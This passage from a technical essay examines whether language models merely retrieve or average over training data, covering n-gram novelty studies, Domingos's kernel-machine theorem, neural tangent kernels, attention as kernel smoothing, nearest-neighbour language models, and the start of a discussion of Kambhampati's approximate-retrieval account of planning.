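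McCoy and colleagues' models could pick only from the 40 most probable tokens. This excludes many unusual pairs, which helps to explain the low novelty of the models' short n-grams. It cannot explain the novelty of their long n-grams, because Merrill and colleagues found that restricting the choice of tokens makes long sequences less novel too. When they adjusted Pythia to strongly favour probable tokens, the share of novel 10-grams fell from 93% to 71%.

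The match also depends on model size. At each position in the output, Merrill and colleagues measured the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurred in the training data. The average was 4.2 tokens for the 70-million-parameter model, 6.2 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 4.7 for recent human text, so the smallest models repeated less than people do and the largest repeated more. McCoy and colleagues' models had at most about 1.6 billion parameters, so size may explain some of the difference between the two studies, although McCoy and colleagues saw no clear effect of size among their own models.

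Larger models do repeat longer sequences, as the defence of the n-gram account predicts, but not nearly enough to support it. Even in Pythia-12B's output, 93% of 10-grams were new, and many of the repeated ones came from software licences and standard code. One 64-token sequence from a licence occurred 45,000 times in the Pile. GPT-2 did sometimes reproduce passages of more than 1,000 words, which McCoy and colleagues suspect occur many times in the training data.

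Text can be novel without being good. GPT-2 coined well-formed words such as "IKEA-ness", and 74% of the sentences from another model that McCoy and colleagues studied had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence. But GPT-2's new sentences fairly often contradicted themselves, and every setting that made the models' text more novel also made it worse by the researchers' measure of quality. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) likewise found that highly novel n-grams in language models' writing often appear in text that makes less sense. As *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out, n-gram novelty also misses paraphrase, because a sentence can share no long sequence with the training data and still repeat what a training document said. These counts therefore rule out wholesale copying but not approximate retrieval, which may change the wording.

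## Gradient descent as kernel regression

A kernel can measure similarity in meaning as well as wording, so it can match paraphrases that n-gram counts miss. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, produces a model whose output is a sum over its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input, provided the training steps are very small. How much this result deflates a network's achievements depends on where the similarity measure comes from.

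### Kernel machines

A kernel machine makes predictions with the formula

y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here x is the new input, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and K is the kernel. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard conditions. The numbers aᵢ and b must not depend on x, and the kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. In effect, such a kernel gives each input a list of numbers, called features, then multiplies two inputs' lists entry by entry and adds up the results (their dot product).

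In most applications a person chooses the kernel beforehand, and training only finds the aᵢ and b. The machine keeps the training examples and compares each new input with them, so it is a good model of a program that only matches new cases to old ones.

### From one training step to a sum over examples

Let f(x) be a network's output for input x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change per unit of change in each parameter. Let eᵢ be the rate at which the loss on training example i falls as the network's output for that example increases. If the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is the target minus the output, yᵢ − f(xᵢ).

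Gradient descent with step size ε changes the parameters w by

Δw = ε Σ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Each example therefore pushes the parameters along its own gradient. If the step is small, the output for a new input x changes by

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δw = ε Σ eᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

The product ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) is the tangent kernel. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output for xᵢ also raise the output for x, so learning from one input changes the output for the other. If the kernel is zero, learning from xᵢ leaves the output for x unchanged.

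Adding up all the steps, in the limit where they become infinitely small, gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained network and Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Domingos then defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. He multiplies and divides each term of the sum by it, which turns the equation into the formula for a kernel machine. In that formula, aᵢ is the average of eᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel, and b is f₀(x). The derivation uses nothing about the network's architecture except that its output changes smoothly with its parameters.

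### A model with one parameter

For example, the model f(x) = wx has gradient x with respect to w, so the tangent kernel of two inputs is their product. Suppose the training examples are x = 1 with the answer 2 and x = 2 with the answer 4, w starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The new input x = 3 has a tangent kernel of 3 with the first example and 6 with the second.

| Step | w before the step | Errors on the two examples | Added by the first example | Added by the second example | Prediction at x = 3 |
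|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 5.25 |
| Total after many steps | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 |

Domingos's formula gives the same result. After three steps, the path kernel is 0.9 with the first example and 1.8 with the second, and the average errors are 7/6 and 7/3. The prediction is 0.9 × 7/6 + 1.8 × 7/3 = 5.25. The steps here are far from infinitely small, but the formula is still exact. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) shows that the approximation error disappears for linear models like this one.

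Similarity in this sense differs from closeness. At x = 1, the trained model predicts 2, of which the example at x = 2 contributes 1.6 and the example at x = 1 only 0.4. The model is also exactly right at x = 3, outside the range of its training data, because its kernel happens to suit the relationship between inputs and answers.

### A superposition of examples

The theorem leads Domingos to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and a network's weights as a superposition of the training examples, so the network compares a new input with all of them at once. He also thinks the theorem helps explain why networks sometimes replay whole training examples and why they can fail quickly as inputs move away from the training data.

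The claim about superposition is literally true of the toy model, whose final weight of 2 is the sum of 0.4 from the first example and 1.6 from the second. But training on the single example x = 5 with the answer 10 would also give a weight of 2, so nobody could tell from the weight which examples produced it. Networks do memorise some passages, but this does not follow from their weights being sums. The toy model has also learned the rule that connects its inputs and answers, yet the theorem still applies to it, so being a sum over examples is no evidence that a model lacks the rule.

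Courtois and colleagues tested what the theorem implies about extrapolation. In one task, the input was a row of 64 positions with two marked, and a network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. They trained the network by plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, and it then answered correctly on all 2,016 possible inputs. Matching inputs by ordinary distance can't solve this task, because two inputs at the same distance from an example can have different answers.

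In a harder version, each row had 128 positions and more marks, and the network had to fill in every stretch between a pair of marks. Courtois and colleagues designed an architecture that could represent the correct algorithm. A wide enough network learned the algorithm from rows with 10 marks and had an error of 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. A variant with extra layers had an error of about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 marks and 10⁻² with 20. In a two-dimensional version, a standard image network filled in test shapes almost perfectly, but on one much more complicated shape its answer overlapped only 51% with the correct one.

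Courtois and colleagues take the failures as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate by similarity. But the theorem doesn't distinguish the networks that failed from those that learned the algorithm, so it doesn't predict either outcome. It also doesn't strictly cover the image network, which they trained with a more complex method than plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent failed on a version of the first task with more than two marks, and they solved it by switching to Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. They could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam, which developers often use to train language models.

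### Weights that depend on the new input

Domingos acknowledges that his aᵢ and b depend on x, whereas in a standard kernel machine they are constants. Each aᵢ is an average weighted by the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ, so if the kernel changes during training, a different x gives a different average. But any function fits the formula if the weights may depend on x. A single training example is enough, with a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and b = 0. The informative part of the theorem is the integral, before Domingos multiplies and divides. Courtois and colleagues describe the network's rate of change at each moment as a kernel machine. The finished network is the accumulated result of many such machines with different kernels.

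Bell and colleagues remove both the dependence on x and the assumption of infinitely small steps. They keep each training example's gradient fixed during a step, as real training does, and average the new input's gradient over the straight line between the old parameters and the new ones. This gives an exact sum of kernel machines, one for each step. For classifiers trained in the usual way, they can combine these into a single kernel machine with constant weights if the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They ensure this by initializing the last layer to zero.

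On MNIST's handwritten digits, the earlier approximation matched the network's predictions poorly, while the corrected version, with each training step divided into 200 parts, matched them closely. Oddly, the exact version's kernel treats an input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a new input. Still, for the networks it covers, the objections about step size and changing weights do not apply to it.

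In Bell and colleagues' version, the weights depend only on the correct labels, so the information about how wrong the network was on each example also moves from the weights into the kernel. The kernel contains it because the gradient of an answer's log-probability shrinks as the network becomes confident of the answer. Bell and colleagues conclude that the kernel represents "nearly all of the information used by the network", and that the final calculation on top of it is trivial.

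The path kernel's dependence on training considerably weakens the deflationary reading. Computing the kernel between a new prompt and a training document requires the network's gradients at every stage of training. These gradients depend on the parameters, which training changes, so only the general form of what Domingos calls a "predefined function" is fixed in advance. He himself notes that all the peaks of a sine wave can be close together under such a kernel, however far apart they are as inputs. A kernel that groups the peaks has captured the wave's repetition, which is what a network would have to learn. As with interpolation in a learned space, the measure of similarity may contain whatever made the network successful.

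### When the kernel stays fixed

The account would be far more deflationary if the kernel did not change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant in a network whose layers are infinitely wide. The kernel then depends only on the network's depth, the type of unit and the spread of the random starting parameters. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression with a similarity measure set before the network saw any data.

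A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why width matters:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vⱼ φ(uⱼx)

Each unit j multiplies the input by uⱼ, applies a fixed function φ, and contributes to the output with weight vⱼ. The tangent kernel is an average over the n units:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(uⱼx) φ(uⱼx′) + vⱼ² φ′(uⱼx) φ′(uⱼx′) xx′]

With many random units, the average that defines the kernel is almost the same for every random initialization. In a network with n units, a training step changes each parameter by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and each such change alters the output by an amount proportional to 1/n. Together, the units can therefore change the output as much as training requires, even though each one hardly changes. With a million units, each parameter moves only a thousandth as far as it would in a network with one unit, so the kernel barely changes.

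For squared error, Jacot and colleagues showed that each component of the error then shrinks exponentially at its own constant rate. But this result depends on the factor 1/√n. A 2022 survey, also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel*, points out that practical networks usually use a different scaling, under which the initial kernel grows without limit as the network gets wider.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels can change. When training changes the features that a network uses to compare inputs, researchers call this feature learning. A small model illustrates it:

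f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

K(x, x′) = (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(u₁x₁′ + u₂x₂′) + v²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

Suppose v starts at 0.1 and u₁ and u₂ start at 0, so the kernel is 0.01(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) and weights the two coordinates equally. If the correct answer is always x₁ and the coordinates are unrelated, training brings v and u₁ close to 1 and leaves u₂ at 0. The kernel becomes about 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, so training on this data has given x₁, the coordinate that determines the answer, twice the weight of x₂.

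Fixed kernels also tend to perform worse than networks that learn features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in experiments, the kernels of infinitely wide networks did well on datasets of a few hundred examples but underperformed on standard tasks. A network that needs to learn features to do well is not just averaging over examples with a measure of similarity fixed before training.

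### Fine-tuning on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the fixed-kernel account on fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, it had to complete the sentence "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They fine-tuned the model on 16 or 64 examples per category, and separately ran kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients.

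Similar accuracy alone would not show that the two processes are alike, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether a linear approximation around the pretrained parameters reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. They counted the kernel as stable if its entries changed by a relative distance of less than 2 on average. They chose both thresholds by hand, and the second is generous, since a kernel would still pass if all its entries doubled.

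The fixed kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently behaved like kernel regression on 8. The table shows average accuracy with 64 examples per category and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 89.7% | 89.2% | Yes |
| Customer reviews, positive or negative | 94.3% | 93.7% | Yes |
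| Type of question | 93.2% | 77.8% | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% | No |
| The same, with more varied texts (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% | No |

The kernel did well at sorting news by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam on that task did not behave like kernel regression, so two processes can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

The prompt made a large difference. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the sentence to be completed with a new classifier, the gap between fine-tuning and the kernel reached 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been 3. They suggest that a good prompt turns the task into one the model was already trained to do in pretraining. The prompt for classifying questions was little more than a colon, which may explain why the kernel failed on that task. They also proved that very wide models show kernel behaviour if pretraining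 has prepared them to solve the task almost perfectly.

Given this theory, the successes support a deflationary account less than they seem to. Where fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, the kernel is computed from the pretrained model's gradients, and the term b in Domingos's formula is the whole pretrained model. On the review tasks, that model was much better than chance before any fine-tuning. The results support the claim that fine-tuning often changes little, but they don't explain how pretraining produced such a useful kernel.

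### Checks on larger models

Malladi and colleagues studied one small model with few examples, but later work has looked at models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the kernels of four models before and during fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two kernels are the same apart from their overall size. The similarity was mostly above 0.99, and at least 0.985 even when training could change every parameter, although the overall size of the kernel did change.

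Two kernels can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if their weaker directions differ completely, because the strongest directions dominate the calculation. Suppose a kernel has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 1. Replacing the weaker direction with a completely different one still gives a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found that a few directions did dominate the related kernels they measured in three language models. Wang and colleagues' own theorem still allows a deviation from fixed-kernel training, at a similarity of 0.99, of up to 14% of the largest change that the original kernel could produce.

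The kernel was nevertheless useful for prediction. Wang and colleagues used it to choose 9,000 general training examples to add to 1,000 examples from a specialised field such as medicine or law. Llama3-8B's average score was 76.6 when trained on the combined set and 68.7 when trained on the specialised examples alone. Randomly chosen examples also helped, but less. The researchers computed the kernel before they trained on the added data, so it gave a prediction in advance, unlike Nguyen's n-gram rules.

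Other measurements suggest that kernel behaviour is a matter of degree. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a penalty for moving away from its pretrained parameters. A moderate penalty reduced the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear approximation from 0.21 to 0.14 on a grammar task and from 0.54 to 0.43 on film reviews, with almost no loss of accuracy. A much stronger penalty reduced it further, to 0.11 and 0.32, but lowered accuracy by 5 and 2 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily equivalent to kernel regression, even on a task where Malladi and colleagues had found kernel behaviour with fewer examples.

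Kowsher and Chen reported that the parameters of LLaMA-3-8B changed by less than 0.011 on average during fine-tuning, and took this to confirm that the fixed-kernel theory applies. This is only indirect evidence, since many small changes can add up to a large one. They call the theory a design model "rather than an exact description" of fine-tuning.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

All of these checks concern supervised fine-tuning. No comparable evidence is known for the pretraining of large language models or for reinforcement learning, though some may exist. This gap is serious because pretraining creates the kernel that fine-tuning uses.

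The kernel may not stay fixed during pretraining. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the training error falls fastest at the start and then ever more slowly. But the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied appeared abruptly partway through training. Language models have a different loss function, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the emergence of a mechanism that was absent at the start looks like feature learning.

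The algebra of a single training step also holds for reinforcement learning, with rewards replacing errors. The examples in the sum are then the model's own attempts at a problem, so even if the finished model were a superposition of its training examples, some of those examples could be solutions no person had written.

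## Attention and nearest-neighbour prediction

The kernel in Domingos's theorem compares a prompt with training examples. A transformer's attention heads also use a much simpler kernel every time the model runs. Some people take this as evidence that language models only average over similar cases.

### One attention step

In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed the same way to estimate an unknown value, which is to average the known values and give more weight to the more similar examples:

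ŷ = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new input, yᵢ is the known value for the example xᵢ, and K is the kernel. Dividing by the sum of the kernel values makes the weights add up to 1.

Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that attention uses this formula. At each position in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query at the current position takes the place of x, the keys at the positions so far take the place of the xᵢ, and their values take the place of the yᵢ. The kernel is

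K(q, kᵢ) = exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists.

Suppose a prompt contains three labelled film reviews followed by an unlabelled one, "Dull and far too slow". To keep the sum short, let each review have a single key, and let the value be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one.

| Review in the prompt | Value | Score, q · k / √d | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
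| "Slow and dull" | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| "Slow but moving" | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| "A joy" | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The output is 0.245 + 0.090, or about 0.33, which is closer to "negative" although two of the three labels are positive. A nearest-neighbour rule would copy the first label and output 0.

The scores depend on matrices that the model learned in training. A head with other matrices might give the same three reviews scores of 0, 1 and 2, and its output would then be 0.91. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) identifies this learned similarity as an important difference from the classical method, which uses the distance between inputs.

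A dot product also differs from a distance. A query of 1 gives more weight to a key of 3 than to a key of 1, even though the second key is identical to the query. The difference disappears if all keys have the same length, because

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q · k

and the first two terms are then the same for every key. As *Local Linear Attention* (2025) notes, attention in models that normalise their queries and keys is exactly the Nadaraya-Watson formula with a Gaussian kernel.

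A head's output is a weighted average of values, so it always lies in their convex hull. This is one place in a language model where interpolation in the strict sense is guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole model, which combines many heads, passes the result through a small feed-forward network, and repeats this over many layers. Shalizi adds that researchers worked on kernel methods for years without getting close to the results of language models, so the formula alone can't explain those results.

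### The prompt and the training data

Attention averages over positions in the prompt. In "the tired dog", a head at the last word can use only "the", "tired" and "dog". Neither "slept" nor "barked" is among them, so the model has to get the next word from elsewhere in its parameters. The six training sentences affect the average only through the model's parameters, which determine the queries, keys and values.

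Shalizi describes a language model in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the model finds contexts in its training data that resemble the current one and samples from the words that followed them. He notes that this can't be literally right, because the model doesn't keep its training data. In the second, the model smooths over the tokens of the current context, and a feed-forward network turns the result into scores for the next token.

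In *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT*, the economist Brad DeLong starts from Shalizi's remarks on kernel smoothing and concludes that ChatGPT interpolates between word sequences and their continuations, and that it is "awful" beyond the edge of its training data. He may be right that it interpolates, but attention is not evidence for this, because the examples that attention averages are in the prompt, not the training data.

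Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied a task in which the two kinds of average give different answers. Each prompt contains noisy examples of a linear rule and a new input, and the model must predict the value there. It can average the rules from its training, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, or it can fit a new rule to the prompt alone. Suppose the training rules were lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt follows a line with a slope of 5. An average of the training rules can never have a slope above 3, while a line fitted to enough examples in the prompt will have a slope close to 5.

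Averaging the training rules is the best strategy for the training problems, so it is puzzling that models ever learn to fit new ones. Turnbull and Simon analysed how a kernel machine learns this task. With little data, it learned the average of the training rules. With more data, it came close to fitting a new rule to each prompt, and with far more, it switched to averaging the training rules. Its error on new rules therefore fell and then rose. Their theory closely matched experiments on up to 50,000 training examples.

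This weakens the deflationary argument even if language models do average over their training data. The kernel machine also averaged over its training data, with a fixed kernel, and at the middle stage it could still handle rules that were not in that data.

### In-context learning as kernel regression

A more careful version of the argument applies only to the prompt. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model given labelled examples predicts the next label by a vote over the labels in the prompt, weighted by each example's similarity to the new input.

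Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that knows exactly how the training text arose and applies Bayes' rule to the prompt. The text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits one token at each. As the number of examples n grows, the difference between this predictor and kernel regression approaches

η²ε + (a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n)

Here ε measures how much the task's text differs from the pretraining text, and η limits the size of the matrices involved. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that a transformer comes close to the ideal predictor. Han and colleagues argue that a transformer could at least perform kernel regression, because a single attention layer can do it once earlier layers have computed the similarities. They call the match between their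 kernel and attention a loose analogy.

They tested the idea on one model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they took the largest attention weight within each example, averaged the labels using these weights, and checked whether the label with the highest score matched the model's own answer.

| Task | Match, best head for the task | Match, one head for all tasks | GPT-J's accuracy |
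|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 84% | 71% | 67% |
| Hateful tweets | 77% | 74% | 54% |
| Offensive tweets | 77% | 74% | 54% |
| Ironic tweets | 73% | 64% | 52% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 63% | 62% | 38% |

The film reviews are the best evidence, since GPT-J could do those tasks. On the other four, its accuracy was close to chance, which is about 50% on the tweets and 33% on MNLI, so a high match means less. If a model performing at chance labels three out of four tweets "not offensive", a rule that always gives that label matches it 75% of the time. Han and colleagues also picked the best of 448 heads after seeing the results, much as Nguyen picked his n-gram rules. The related figure of 97% on MNLI for kernel regression on a single head's features is hard to believe.

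Han and colleagues acknowledge two facts that their account doesn't explain. Models are sensitive to the order of the examples, but reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. Models also perform surprisingly well when the labels in the prompt are random, which should make a vote over those labels inaccurate.

The account also leaves out most of the network. The heads that matched best were in the middle layers, so many earlier layers had already processed the reviews. A head that gives the most weight to reviews with the same sentiment can determine the answer by a vote, but the network has to recognise the sentiment first. A vote can also only return an answer that is already in the prompt. After "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Japan:", it could only return Paris or Rome, whereas a language model can answer "Tokyo".

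In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) took a transformer that classifies rows of a table and replaced its final step with a weighted average of the labels it had been given. The resulting model did about as well as comparable models on 55 datasets. So a simple average can be good enough as a last step if the rest of the network supplies a good measure of similarity.

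In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested regression rather than classification. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy points from a newly generated function and asked for its value at another input. The models' errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest point's value. With enough points, the errors often approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a form of kernel regression, even though that method was given the kernel used to generate the functions.

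This is strong evidence against copying from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out averaging. Copying a single point also copies its noise, so even if the nearest point were at exactly the right input, the typical error would be √2 (about 1.4) times that of a perfect predictor. Averaging several nearby points would reduce this error. Gaussian-process regression is itself a weighted sum of the known values, though some of the weights can be negative, so its predictions can fall outside the range of those values.

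### A language model with a store of examples

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a nearest-neighbour language model in *Generalization through Memorization*. They ran a trained transformer over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and stored each token with the list of 1,024 numbers the model used to represent the context before it.

To predict the next token, the program computes the same kind of list, f(x), for the new context x and finds the 1,024 stored contexts with the smallest squared distance d from it. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it:

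p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbours followed by y

As with infini-gram, the program then mixes the result with the transformer's prediction, giving the neighbours a weight of λ and the transformer 1 − λ. The best λ was 0.25. Mixing reduced the perplexity on test text from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training.

In one example, the context describes a New Zealand rugby team that had made "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The transformer gave this word a probability of 0.124. The search found a sentence from another article about the same tour, ending in "a lasting impact on the development", and gave "development" a probability of 0.998. Other neighbours that continued "impact on the" with "district" or "game" received almost no weight. The mixture gives 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or 0.34.

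Mixing in predictions from an n-gram model instead of nearest-neighbour search improved perplexity by only 0.2, so most of the search's benefit came from its learned measure of similarity. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that learning which contexts are alike is easier than learning what comes next. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" have the same continuations, without knowing any of the titles.

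"Generalization through Memorization" reports its best result for retrieval with a model trained on only 100 million tokens, whose perplexity was 19.59 without retrieval. Training on about 3 billion tokens instead reduced perplexity to 15.17, but letting the first model search those 3 billion tokens, without further training, reduced it to 13.73. Looking up examples therefore worked better than training on them, at least for a transformer with 247 million parameters.

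### Where the gain comes from

Strangely, searching the training text helps a model that has already trained on it. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested several explanations on a similar model. The search lowered that model's perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1.

A little over half of the gain did not require stored examples. In its final step, an ordinary language model compares its representation of the context with a learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The search uses a representation from slightly earlier in the last layer. When Xu and colleagues trained a second set of these lists on that earlier representation and mixed the two predictions, perplexity fell to 20.35 without any search.

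Two details of the search also mattered. The program finds neighbours only approximately, to save time, and this gave a better perplexity (19.17) than an exact search (19.74). Xu and colleagues suspect that the exact search fits the training text too closely. The other detail was a temperature setting, which controls how much more weight the closest neighbours get than distant ones.

Memorisation alone did not explain the improvement. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a transformer until it predicted its training text perfectly, but mixing this model with the original improved perplexity by only 0.1, and Xu and colleagues found no benefit from an overfitted model. The stored examples did contribute, since perplexity kept falling as the store grew and larger sets of trained token lists did not make up the difference.

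### Better prediction without better answers

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, asked whether the lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added stores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Each store reduced perplexity on the kind of text it held.

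On tasks that mainly require recognising a pattern, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the stores mostly helped a little. Llama-2's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0% with the first store. But the gains were uneven, and some had little to do with retrieving relevant passages. The store of mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. Geng and colleagues examined one example in which the retrieved passages were positive in tone but unrelated to the film, and attributed the correct answer to coincidence.

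On reasoning tasks, the stores mostly lowered performance slightly. Llama-2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the first store. One question asked how many instruments there were in total among three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the store, it answered 10, a number that had followed a stored passage about counting passwords. Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The model alone answered correctly, but the search found only *Stargate* actors, and the combined system named the wrong one.

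Geng and colleagues tested whether poor retrieval was the cause by building stores that contained the test questions with their answers, so the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Benchmark | Model alone | With the Wikipedia, news and reviews store | With the correct answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice, science) | 55.8% | 53.8% | 95.6% |
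| Natural Questions | 23.6% | 24.0% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 25.1% | 24.5% | 49.9% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the failures on reasoning tasks can't be due to retrieval alone. The results only partly support this, because the scores rose a great deal and remained just as low on Natural Questions, which includes simple questions such as which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK. Difficulty in combining facts therefore can't fully explain the failures.

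The mixing formula may partly explain the weak reasoning results. In the main tests, λ, the weight on the neighbours' prediction, was at most 0.3. Suppose all the neighbours predict the right token but the model gives a wrong one a probability of 0.5. After mixing at λ = 0.3, the wrong token still has 0.35, while the right one has 0.3 plus whatever the model contributes. A model that read the retrieved passages in its prompt could weigh them differently, so these results do not show that retrieval in general is useless for reasoning.

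### Rare words and grammar

If a store helps anywhere, it should help with words a model has seldom seen. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested this with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They used GPT-2 XL and a smaller model trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear, and sorted the sentences by how common their words were.

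On relative clauses, GPT-2 XL alone was right 89% of the time with common words but only 41% with rare ones, which is worse than guessing. With 16 retrieved neighbours, those scores rose to 95% and 70%. Retrieval therefore narrowed the gap between common and rare words from 48 percentage points to 25. It also narrowed the gap on the other two kinds of grammar tested and in the smaller model, but never closed it. The benefit may be specific to grammar, since Liu and Kim cite a 2025 study by Nishida and colleagues in which the same method did not improve the prediction of rare tokens in ordinary text.

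When Liu and Kim retrieved sentences by word meaning alone, accuracy was mostly no better than without retrieval, and often worse. On rare-word items, randomly chosen sentences with the right grammatical structure helped at least as much as the most similar sentences without that structure. A nearest-neighbour account of grammar therefore needs a kernel that detects grammatical structure.

### Whether the model is already a nearest-neighbour predictor

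If a language model already predicted by finding nearest neighbours in its training text, letting it search a store of that text with the same measure of similarity should not improve its predictions. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiment, adding such a store reduced perplexity by 14%, so their transformer was not predicting this way. Xu and colleagues found that much of the gain came from using a second representation, which complicates this inference. A model might still resemble a nearest-neighbour predictor that measures similarity in some other way.

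The neighbours could not have replaced the model either. Xu and colleagues found that the search alone had infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any token that none of the 1,024 neighbours votes for. Geng and colleagues' examples include questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly with the neighbours. Those stores were much smaller than the models' training text, so this is weaker evidence about a search through all of that text.

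In Xu and colleagues' preliminary tests on models with 82 to 774 million parameters, less capable models gained more from a store. Larger models may have learned more of what a store contains, or they may predict better by other means. Perplexity can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures how well each predictor matches the text, not how often the two predictors agree.

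## Approximate retrieval and the planning tests

Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval involves neither a store of examples nor a formula for similarity, so the results on kernels and nearest neighbours don't count against it. But it makes a prediction about planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The prediction held for the models his group tested up to mid-2024. It has since failed for the best models, and Kambhampati has revised the account.

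### Why completion would be retrieval

A database uses an index to find a stored record and returns the record unchanged. A language model has no index and has to reconstruct its answer, which is why Kambhampati calls the retrieval approximate. He also calls the models "n-gram models on steroids" and describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model, because it predicts each token from the previous 3,000. In this loose sense, any program that reads a limited context is an n-gram model, whatever it computes, so the label alone adds little.

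He doubts that models plan mainly because planning often requires searching through many combinations of actions, which takes longer on harder problems. A standard language model spends about the same time on each token however hard the problem is. If it answers straight away, it has little opportunity to search, so the natural explanation is that its answer is a guess from memory. The argument is weaker for a model that first writes pages of intermediate text, because such a model can do more computation on harder problems.

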